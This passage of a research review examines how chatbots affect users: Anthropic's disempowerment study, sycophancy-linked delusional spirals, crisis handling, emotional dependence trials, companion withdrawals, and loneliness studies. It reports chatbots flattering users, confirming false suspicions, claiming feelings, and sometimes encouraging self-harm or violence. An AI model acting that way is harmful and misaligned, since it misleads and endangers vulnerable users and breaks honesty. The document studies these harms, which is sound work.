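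| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are approximate, partly because the check on the ratings was lenient. The model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level is quite a large error on a four-level scale.

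The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

The researchers point out that the potential to disempower someone doesn't always lead to harm. A doctor has that potential with a patient, and what matters is how the doctor uses it. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the chatbot's suggestions in ways that didn't seem to fit their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by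 Claude and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because few people go back to a chat to report that the advice turned out badly.

In Anthropic's study, flattery was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, while outright invention was rare. A user would describe a suspicion, such as that colleagues were watching them. Claude would answer with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user would build on that answer. Flattery doesn't explain everything in the study, since Claude could write every text message in a man's courtship without praising him. Because users asked for these scripts and verdicts and usually accepted them, Anthropic considers reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient.

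Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held for each kind of distortion. The share was below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having made a judgement or taken an action that wasn't really their own. It was still above average when users had adopted a false belief.

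This difference matters to any company that trains on users' ratings, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. People can tell when a message to a girlfriend backfires, and the company can learn of it from their ratings, but someone who believes a falsehood has no reason to complain. Some people do realise later. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit user whose chatbot had endorsed every suspicion about a colleague. The user eventually decided that they had been reading too much into things and that following the advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict.

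The ratings can't show that users prefer disempowering replies as such. Users choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. The researchers therefore also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose among up to 32 drafts for each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Its choices were disempowering about as often as the drafts overall, so it neither amplified nor corrected the problem.

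Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the same topics. The researchers don't know why. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, users may report fewer ordinary failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

The study looked at conversations one at a time, so it can't show how months of asking an AI for verdicts affect a person. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and others and by Luettgau and others, neither of which found lasting psychological or social benefits. According to Luettgau and others, people readily followed the AI's personal advice, but doing so did not improve their well-being.

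### Delusions and crises

By November 2025, Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues at The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

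*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study led from Stanford, examined such conversations in much more detail. The team collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, whom it found through a survey, a support organisation and journalists. The logs came from people who said chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, or from their families, and the team excluded any that showed no signs of delusion. About half of the logs involved invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the belief that an AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide. Another had started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

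The researchers used a language model to label each message for 28 features. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one sign of sycophancy, but the definition was broad. It included restating what the user had just said, which occurred in 36% of the chatbots' messages and which ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, also did. It is more telling that 37.5% of the messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. One chatbot described a user's idea as "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The labels were only moderately reliable, agreeing with the researchers' judgements 78% of the time.

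The chatbots often handled crises badly. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages. The chatbots discouraged violence in about 17% of these cases and encouraged it in a third, although one passage of the paper gives the figure for encouragement as 17%. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, and about 12% were with its successor, GPT-5. GPT-5 also showed sycophancy, but the sample was too small to compare the two.

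OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced changes to how the chatbot responds to people in distress, estimated how many users show signs of such problems. The Decoder reports the estimates as 0.07% of weekly users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showing signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and 0.15% showing signs of emotional dependence. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. OpenAI describes the figures as rough and says the groups overlap.

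### Whether flattery causes delusions

OpenAI's estimates count people who show signs of illness, whatever caused it. Roughly 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, according to the World Health Organization, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would include many people with psychosis even if it had no effect on anyone's mind. The company can detect only what people type, so its estimates will miss those who don't mention their delusions and may include some who are writing fiction.

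Reporters and researchers chose the newspaper's cases and the 19 chat logs because something had gone wrong, so these cases can't show how often this happens. They also include nobody who had similar conversations and stayed well. If chatbots flatter healthy users just as much, the amount of flattery in the logs doesn't explain why these people became ill. The illness may also have shaped the conversations. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, write for hours and keep returning to grand ideas, and a chatbot trained to be agreeable will go along with them.

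In the logs, the chatbots endorsed false beliefs, claimed to have feelings and sometimes encouraged people who were talking about violence. This is a failure whether or not it caused anyone's illness.

Uncritical validation is a plausible mechanism. According to some psychological accounts of psychosis, an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people validate it instead of testing it against reality. The man who quarrelled with his brother became 94% confident after two worthless answers, and some people in the Stanford study exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot. A simulation by Chandra and others (2026) suggests that a sycophantic chatbot could draw even a perfectly rational user into a delusional spiral.

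The combined evidence makes it likely that flattery worsens delusions in some people already prone to them. Mental health professionals told The New York Times that many people may be prone to delusions, citing studies that put the share at 5% to 15% of the population. It is much less clear whether flattery can cause delusions in people who are not prone to them.

AI companies are in the best position to test whether flattery contributes to mania, because they already run A/B tests. If users randomly assigned a more flattering version later showed more signs of mania than other users, prior illness couldn't explain the difference, because large groups chosen at random would have started with about the same rate of it.

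## How emotional dependence on a chatbot forms

OpenAI estimates that only a small share of ChatGPT's users show signs of emotional dependence. Researchers have suggested several steps by which a person might come to need a chatbot.

Suppose a nurse on night shifts asks a chatbot to improve her CV. It replies warmly and asks how she feels about leaving her job. Human-like cues such as these make software feel like company, and TechRadar's *I looked into how AI chatbots respond to emotions* identifies typing indicators and memory as others. The nurse then confides that her manager humiliates her, which she has told nobody else. The chatbot comforts her, and again the following week at four in the morning, when her friends are asleep. According to PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, people bond with a chatbot when it makes them feel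 understood and validated. Each good experience also raises her expectations of the next, so she begins to open the app before she thinks of ringing anyone. When the company later changes the model and its familiar manner disappears, she feels unsettled.

People can stop at any step in this sequence, and someone might confide in a chatbot for years without minding when it is unavailable. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Experiments support the idea that human-like cues increase attachment, but their results on disclosure are mixed. Habit is the least tested step, because testing it properly would require controlling how much people use a chatbot.

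### How researchers measure dependence

Most studies ask people how far they agree with a list of statements. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, surveyed ChatGPT users in November 2024. Some of their statements correspond roughly to the proposed steps:

| Step | Statement in the survey |
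|---|---|
| Human-like cues | "ChatGPT displays human-like sensitivity" |
| Disclosure | "I can tell ChatGPT things I don't feel comfortable sharing with other people" |
| Comfort | "ChatGPT has supported me in coping with difficult emotional situations" |
| Distress at absence | "I will feel upset if I lose access to ChatGPT" |
| Distress at a change | "I will feel upset if ChatGPT's 'personality' changes significantly" |

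Only the statements about distress test for dependence directly. None of the survey's questions covers habit, which is easier to see in usage records.

OpenAI received 4,076 survey responses, 2,333 from a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud, and 1,743 from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to expect to be upset by a change, to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held the last two views. The survey may have missed some of the most dependent people because it appeared as an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website, while the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

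The researchers also used a language model to label conversations for emotional signs, such as affection towards the chatbot or distress at its absence. They looked closely at about 6,000 power users who mostly wrote or spoke English. Most of them rarely or never showed most of the signs. An average across all users would hide the top tenth, who showed the signs regularly, including a few people who showed them in more than half of their conversations.

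Over the three months of the study, signs of dependence stayed level or declined for most power users and increased only in a small group. If heavy use generally led to dependence, the signs should have become more frequent. Some decline was likely anyway, because people entered the study on a day of unusually heavy use. Phang and colleagues also knew nothing about events in these users' lives, so they couldn't tell whether the increases came from the chatbot or from something like a bereavement.

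### The four-week trial

The same team ran a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 completed the study.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They instructed the neutral voice to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and the engaging one to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". They also gave each participant one of three tasks. Some people got a personal topic every day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, others got a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine conditions with about 109 people in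 each.

The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The dependence score was the average of nine answers, each on a scale from 1 to 5, to a questionnaire adapted from research on dependence between people. Participants first answered it at the end of week one, so the trial can't show how much dependence formed in the first few days.

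The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effect of ChatGPT's voice or the task on any outcome. Phang and colleagues summarise the original analysis, from March 2025, as finding that people who used either of its two voices were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot.

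Adjusting for how long people talked can hide harm. If the engaging voice leads people to talk for longer, and longer conversations make them more dependent, then comparing only people who talked for the same length of time removes that harm from the results. This is a realistic worry, because the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. The unadjusted comparison is safer, and it shows no clear benefit or harm.

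This has a few possible explanations. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but users did not clearly express more emotion in response. The text version showed emotional cues more often than either voice, so it was not an emotionally neutral baseline. Most participants also used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes.

Outside the trial, voice conversations on ChatGPT showed most of the emotional signs three to ten times as often as text conversations. Randomly assigning people to voice did not reproduce this difference, so Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

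### Why the heaviest users did worse

How much people used the chatbot predicted outcomes better than the condition they were in, and heavier users did worse whichever version they had. By the end, participants in the top deciles of use had become significantly more dependent, reported more problematic use and had less contact with other people.

The researchers couldn't tell whether heavy use caused these outcomes, because they did not randomise how long people used the chatbot. They set a minimum of 140 minutes over the four weeks and let people use it as much as they liked beyond that. To randomise usage, they would have had to require some participants to talk to ChatGPT for, say, two hours a day. People forced to do this would not behave like people who wanted to, and if heavy use is harmful, the researchers would have harmed them.

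Heavy use could therefore be a symptom of something else. People who had less social contact at the start did use the chatbot more, but the correlation was only −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use. Heavier use was more strongly linked to a later fall in contact (−0.22), though this still accounts for under 5% of the variation. Initial isolation, as the questionnaire measured it, explains little of the pattern. But a break-up in week two, for example, might well have led a participant to use the chatbot more, feel more dependent on it and see fewer people.

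Personality may matter too. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, people who tended more towards attachment in relationships and people who saw the AI as a friend were more likely to experience negative effects. The researchers say they can't establish causation for these factors either. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so even the average changes over the month could have had other causes.

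A better test would be to pay some heavy users to cut down, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media. If their dependence fell relative to that of heavy users who weren't paid, temperament couldn't explain the difference.

### Steering a model towards friendship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised the chatbot's behaviour much more precisely. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open Meta model that represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", another list of numbers that pushes these representations towards relationship-seeking behaviour when the model adds it to them:

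h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal representation, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. With λ = 0, the model behaves as usual. Positive doses make it more likely to joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and signal that it cares about the user. Negative doses make it colder and more formal. The researchers used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A vector allows finer steps than written instructions such as "be friendly", and users can't talk the model out of it. In a preliminary test with 297 people, the behaviour increased steadily with the dose and the replies lost little coherence.

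In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy debates, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

The trial uses a distinction from research on motivation between liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting, the drive to have it again. They usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when conversations ended, and they also asked about plans to seek AI companionship.

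The table gives the average difference between the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) and the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
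| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

Kirk and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that human-like cues cause attachment, because the researchers assigned the cues at random. Consistent with this, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found among 183 participants that a companion chatbot's social effects depended on how far people attributed human qualities to it. But the study did not manipulate those attributions, so it is weaker evidence of causation.

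Liking and wanting then diverged. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points, because they had come to find the former slightly less engaging and the latter more so. A developer who compares models in single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like the relationship-seeking one after a month. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased in every group, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking models.

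The increase in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people might feel similar sadness at the end of any pleasant routine. Sadness is also only a rough measure of wanting. Since the researchers set the timetable, the trial can't show whether people who felt sadder would have used the chatbot more.

To supplement the questionnaires, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the study, and 44% did so. The paper describes people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation, but this is based on an odds ratio of 2.02, which implies that about 28% said goodbye after one conversation. The single-conversation group came from a separate study with 1,506 participants. People were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so this trial didn't fully randomise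 the amount of use either.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency formation. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. The difference was larger, about one more person for every 11, between people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model and those who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern is far from a disorder, because it would include someone whose sadness rose a little as the study ended and whose ratings of the model had slipped.

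Liking and attachment both peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of about 0.5, and people found the most relationship-seeking version off-putting. The researchers also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased over time. The median 2025 model behaved roughly like Llama with a dose of 0.28. If a company made such a model somewhat warmer because users preferred it, the change would also move the model closer to the level that produced the most attachment. People's mood was briefly better after conversations, but the warmer versions brought no measurable improvement in their emotional or social health.

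The results for disclosure are less clear. Discussing emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with discussing policy, and the gap widened over the month. But one measure of reliance was whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and someone assigned to debate housing policy had less reason to. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, personal topics did not increase dependence.

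Memory had little effect in Kirk's trial, even though participants clearly noticed when their model had it. Relationship-seeking models seemed more personalised even to participants whose model had no memory, so a friendly manner may give people much of the feeling of being known.

### Attachment or addiction

Researchers disagree about whether to call dependence on a chatbot an addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that the word fits some users. They describe people who escape into role-play, become absorbed in a companion, or fall into "epistemic rabbit holes", where they can't stop looking for more information. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) explains the "genie" in the title as a chatbot's ability to grant almost any request instantly and with little effort.

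The evidence comes from 334 online posts and comments, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. Many users described symptoms that match established criteria for behavioural addiction, such as thinking about the chatbot constantly and failing to quit. One user reported chest pain when not chatting, according to The Brighter Side of News' *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more*. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that chatbot addiction is not a clinical diagnosis.

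The main argument for the word is that "attachment" doesn't describe everyone who is in trouble. A student who deletes a role-play app every Sunday, reinstalls it every Monday and fails an exam has lost control of their use, whatever they feel about the characters. Someone who asks a chatbot about physics until dawn may feel no affection for it.

Critics answer that researchers can use this method to find addiction in almost anything. In 2015 the psychologist Joël Billieux and colleagues warned that researchers were turning everyday activities into disorders by adapting the symptoms of drug addiction to fit them. Billieux and others raised a similar objection to "ChatGPT addiction" in 2025. Constant thoughts and distress at separation are also normal in someone who has just fallen in love. These critics say addiction requires a lasting loss of control and serious harm, which researchers can't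 establish from a few hundred posts about the problem.

"Attachment" isn't neutral either, because psychologists use it for a bond with someone a person turns to for safety, and such bonds are usually healthy. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in human relationships, but mutual understanding normally deepens as it does. In their trial, people felt less understood as the weeks went on. Yet the results don't closely resemble drug addiction, because the highest dose put people off and the researchers found no general decline in well-being.

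Whether heavy users are called "addicted" or "attached" affects what people do about the problem. Cutting off access sounds like treatment for an addiction, but it may feel like a bereavement to someone who is attached. "Addiction" seems justified for people who keep trying and failing to stop while their work, health or relationships suffer. It is too strong a word for the larger group who would merely be upset to lose a chatbot.

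### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies sometimes take a chatbot companion away from users who depend on it, which researchers could hardly do just to study the effects. These losses serve as rough natural experiments. Because the company chooses the date, a bad week in one user's life can't explain why many users become distressed at once.

In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app, soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Companions that had been affectionate the day before now changed the subject. Some users compared the change to a lobotomy, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in 2024 and found that users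 who thought their companion had lost its identity tended to mourn it and to value the new version less. The app still worked and the companion still had the same name, so these users evidently wanted more than access to a chatbot.

OpenAI's customers reacted similarly in August 2025, when the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Some said they had lost a friend, while others complained that the new model wrote worse or disrupted their work. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

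These protests show that losing a chatbot can cause real grief, but not how many users were dependent on it. Users who weren't much bothered had little reason to post. Grief is also a normal response to losing something valued, and some of the anger came from customers who felt they had paid for one product and received another. Dependence would be clearer if people still couldn't sleep, work or calm themselves without the chatbot months later, which forum posts from the first few days can't show.

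In November 2025, Character.AI began to cut off users under 18 from their chatbot companions. The company had announced the change in advance and had first limited them to two hours a day. Many still posted about their grief, and one wrote, "I cried over it for days", according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025).

The app's adult users may now lose their chatbots too. After filing for bankruptcy, the company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (October 2026) that it would wind down the platform if no buyer made a workable offer. The announcement linked to support resources, which suggests that the company expected some users to take the news badly.

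## Whether chatbots crowd out other people

Someone can grieve for a chatbot and still see friends every week, so attachment alone doesn't show that a chatbot has replaced other people. The three main hypotheses about how chatbots affect people's social lives are that they replace human contact, supplement it or prepare people for it.

Suppose a man moves to a new city and starts talking to a companion app every evening. If the app replaces human contact, it takes up some evenings he would otherwise have spent with colleagues or on the phone to his sister, so people who use chatbots more should see others less. If the app only supplements human contact, he talks to it when nobody else is free. His time with people should stay the same, and the app should help most when users have few people to turn to. If the app prepares him for company, he might rehearse inviting a colleague to lunch and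 then do it. He should see more people after a few months, even if he deletes the app.

Each hypothesis could be true of different people. Most trials measure loneliness, which alone can't show whether chatbots crowd out other people. Psychologists define loneliness as a gap between the contact people want and the contact they have, so an app could make the man less lonely either by helping him make friends or by making him content without them.

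### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes on one of five activities and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to an AI companion posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
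| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger online did, and clearly more than doing nothing. The abstract also says that it reduced loneliness more than YouTube did, but the published statistics imply that the 3.7-point difference could be due to chance in groups this small. The figures for the disguised chatbot are less reliable because they cover only the 37% of that group who believed they were talking to a person.

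A later experiment with 1,381 people gives stronger evidence. De Freitas and colleagues built three chatbots on GPT-4: a caring companion, a businesslike assistant, and one limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't change significantly with the limited chatbot. The companion's advantage over the limited chatbot was half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but fifteen minutes with a program that can't chat is easy to improve on. The analysis suggested that the companion worked mainly by making people feel heard.

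The team also had people talk to the companion every day for a week. Loneliness fell by about six points during the average session. But it also declined over the week in a control group that only answered the daily questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the relief built up from day to day.

### Whether the relief lasts

The most favourable long trial involved 120 severely lonely students in China. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes how Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly assigned half of them to use Replika on a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings and completing psychological assessments. The other half had access to counselling and mental health events. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. It also reported less social anxiety and more confidence in social situations,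 as one would expect if chatbots prepare people for company.

However, the students probably knew which treatment the researchers hoped would work, and all the loneliness scores were self-reported. The detailed plan may also have helped independently of the chatbot.

In a three-week trial, Guingrich and Graziano assigned participants either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but they didn't score significantly better on the questionnaire about social health. People may therefore misjudge how a chatbot has affected their social lives.

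One exception was that after one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to, but the difference had disappeared by the end. The chatbot may have made them want more human contact or reminded them of what they lacked. The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues also found no significant effect of the type of chatbot on loneliness.

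### A chatbot against a fellow student

Talking to a chatbot can be better than nothing and still be a poor choice when a person is available. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend.

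UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, was no better than journaling at easing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after journaling. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep up the routine afterwards.

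This result seems to conflict with the 15-minute experiment, in which the chatbot did as well as a person, but that experiment measured how people felt straight after a conversation, and the human partners were strangers they would probably never meet again. A fellow student can become a friend, and many first-semester students need one. Their old support networks are fading and new ones have yet to form, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*.

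Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to express empathy in return when their partner was a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. This would explain why a chatbot could improve people's mood but leave them just as lonely, though the trial wasn't designed to test it.

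The result may not apply to everyone, since a university is full of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, told UBC that AI companions might be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. For someone who can't leave the house and has nobody to text, it may be fairer to compare the chatbot with the journal than with another person.

### Chatbots designed to send people to each other

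Developers can also build chatbots that encourage users to spend time with other people. Linthicum reports that this was a central theme of a Stanford workshop in November 2025, where researchers, companies and campaigners discussed AI companions as a way to practise for human relationships. The workshop's report lists reduced loneliness, practice of social skills and safe exploration of identity among the possible benefits, and dependency, isolation and manipulation among the risks. It leaves the net effect as an open question.

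Flourish, the wellness app that never manipulated departing users in the audit of companion apps, follows this approach. Its chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 486 students at three US institutions either the app or a place on a waiting list. Over six weeks, loneliness fell in both groups but slightly faster among app users, who also gained a stronger sense of belonging.

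The extra fall in loneliness was very small, with a standardised coefficient of −0.03. The waiting-list group had no substitute activity, so any regular exercise in reflection might have produced the same benefit. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company, owns shares in it, and led the audit in which Flourish did best. The trial is encouraging, but an independent team should repeat it with a comparison app that doesn't direct users to other people.

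### Why lonely users don't prove that chatbots cause loneliness

The case for harm relies mostly on studies of people who chose to use companion apps. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Nature Human Behaviour, August 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. With intensity of chatbot use adjusted for, this group scored about half a point lower on the study's well-being scale than people with other main reasons. Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, so time spent would again have been a misleading measure.

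Among people who mainly wanted companionship, well-being was even lower for those who disclosed more about themselves. This finding is less secure than the first because it appeared when the researchers classified people by their stated main reason for using the chatbot, but wasn't statistically significant when they used people's own descriptions of their relationship with it.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and confided in them more. The researchers found no evidence that companionship use was linked to better outcomes for these people than for others, as would be expected if chatbots made up for a lack of friends.

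As the researchers acknowledge, the study can't show that using chatbots for companionship caused the lower well-being, because they surveyed everyone only once. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* makes a stronger claim, that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse.

The main difficulty is that people who choose companion apps differ from those who don't. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* surveyed student Replika users and found that 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in earlier studies of US students. Many may have been lonely before they downloaded the app.

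Selection can even make a helpful app look harmful. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. A companion app attracts 80 of the lonely people and 80 of the other 800. If the app then cures a quarter of its lonely users, 60 of its 160 users (38%) are still lonely, compared with 120 of the 840 non-users (14%). A survey would find far more loneliness among users, although the app had harmed nobody and cured 20 people.

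### Study designs that deal with selection

Random assignment removes this problem, but participants in most of the trials were asked to chat for only five to fifteen minutes a day, which can't displace much of anyone's social life. The trials therefore provide little evidence about someone who role-plays for four hours every night.

Following the same people over time lets researchers see whether loneliness or chatbot use increases first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. Increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness when they measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

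Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that it is intuitive that lonelier people turn to AI, but more surprising that doing so may make them lonelier. The paper cautions that the analyses were exploratory and that the possible harm appeared on only one of the two measures. A bereavement in the middle of the year could also have increased both chatbot use and loneliness.

Few long studies measure displacement directly. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This fits the displacement hypothesis, but the researchers measured in-person time only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use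 had reduced it or whether people who already spent little time with others had turned to chatbots.

The estimates suggest that reduced in-person contact explains less than half of the link between chatbot engagement and lower well-being, although the abstract describes it as the main explanation. An increase of one standard deviation in engagement went with well-being about 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, and in-person contact accounted for about 0.02 of that. Most of the original participants did not take the second survey, largely because they had left the recruitment platform. The researchers adjusted for differences they could observe between those who returned and those who didn't.

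Another approach is to match each new user of an AI companion with a similar person who hasn't started using one, then compare how both change. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) did this with Reddit users and found mixed effects, including more language about loneliness. Matching accounts for differences that show up in people's earlier posts, but not for events they never mentioned, such as a break-up.

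Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying how people become attached to general chatbots, partly through court documents about alleged harms. As Lindahl (2026) explains in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, outsiders have little access to private conversations, and court documents sometimes describe a relationship from beginning to end. These documents could reveal warning signs, but the cases are highly unrepresentative because people sue only when something has gone badly wrong. The team is also exploring conversations between chatbots and simulated users. This makes it easy to vary a chatbot's behaviour, but simulated users have no real relationships for it to displace. The project hasn't yet reported any findings on displacement.

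### When a patient chatbot makes people seem demanding

A chatbot could also damage relationships without taking time away from them. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a bad day at work, and it lets her talk for as long as she likes and agrees with her. She then tells her husband, who is tired, interrupts with a story about his own day and asks whether her boss might have had a point. She might have been happy with that conversation before she started using the chatbot, but now it may disappoint her.

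Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this comparison effect in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a flattering chatbot or a neutral one, then thought about discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected that making the other person understand would take more effort. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations), but the second suggests how a chatbot might take the place of confiding in a friend, even when one is available.

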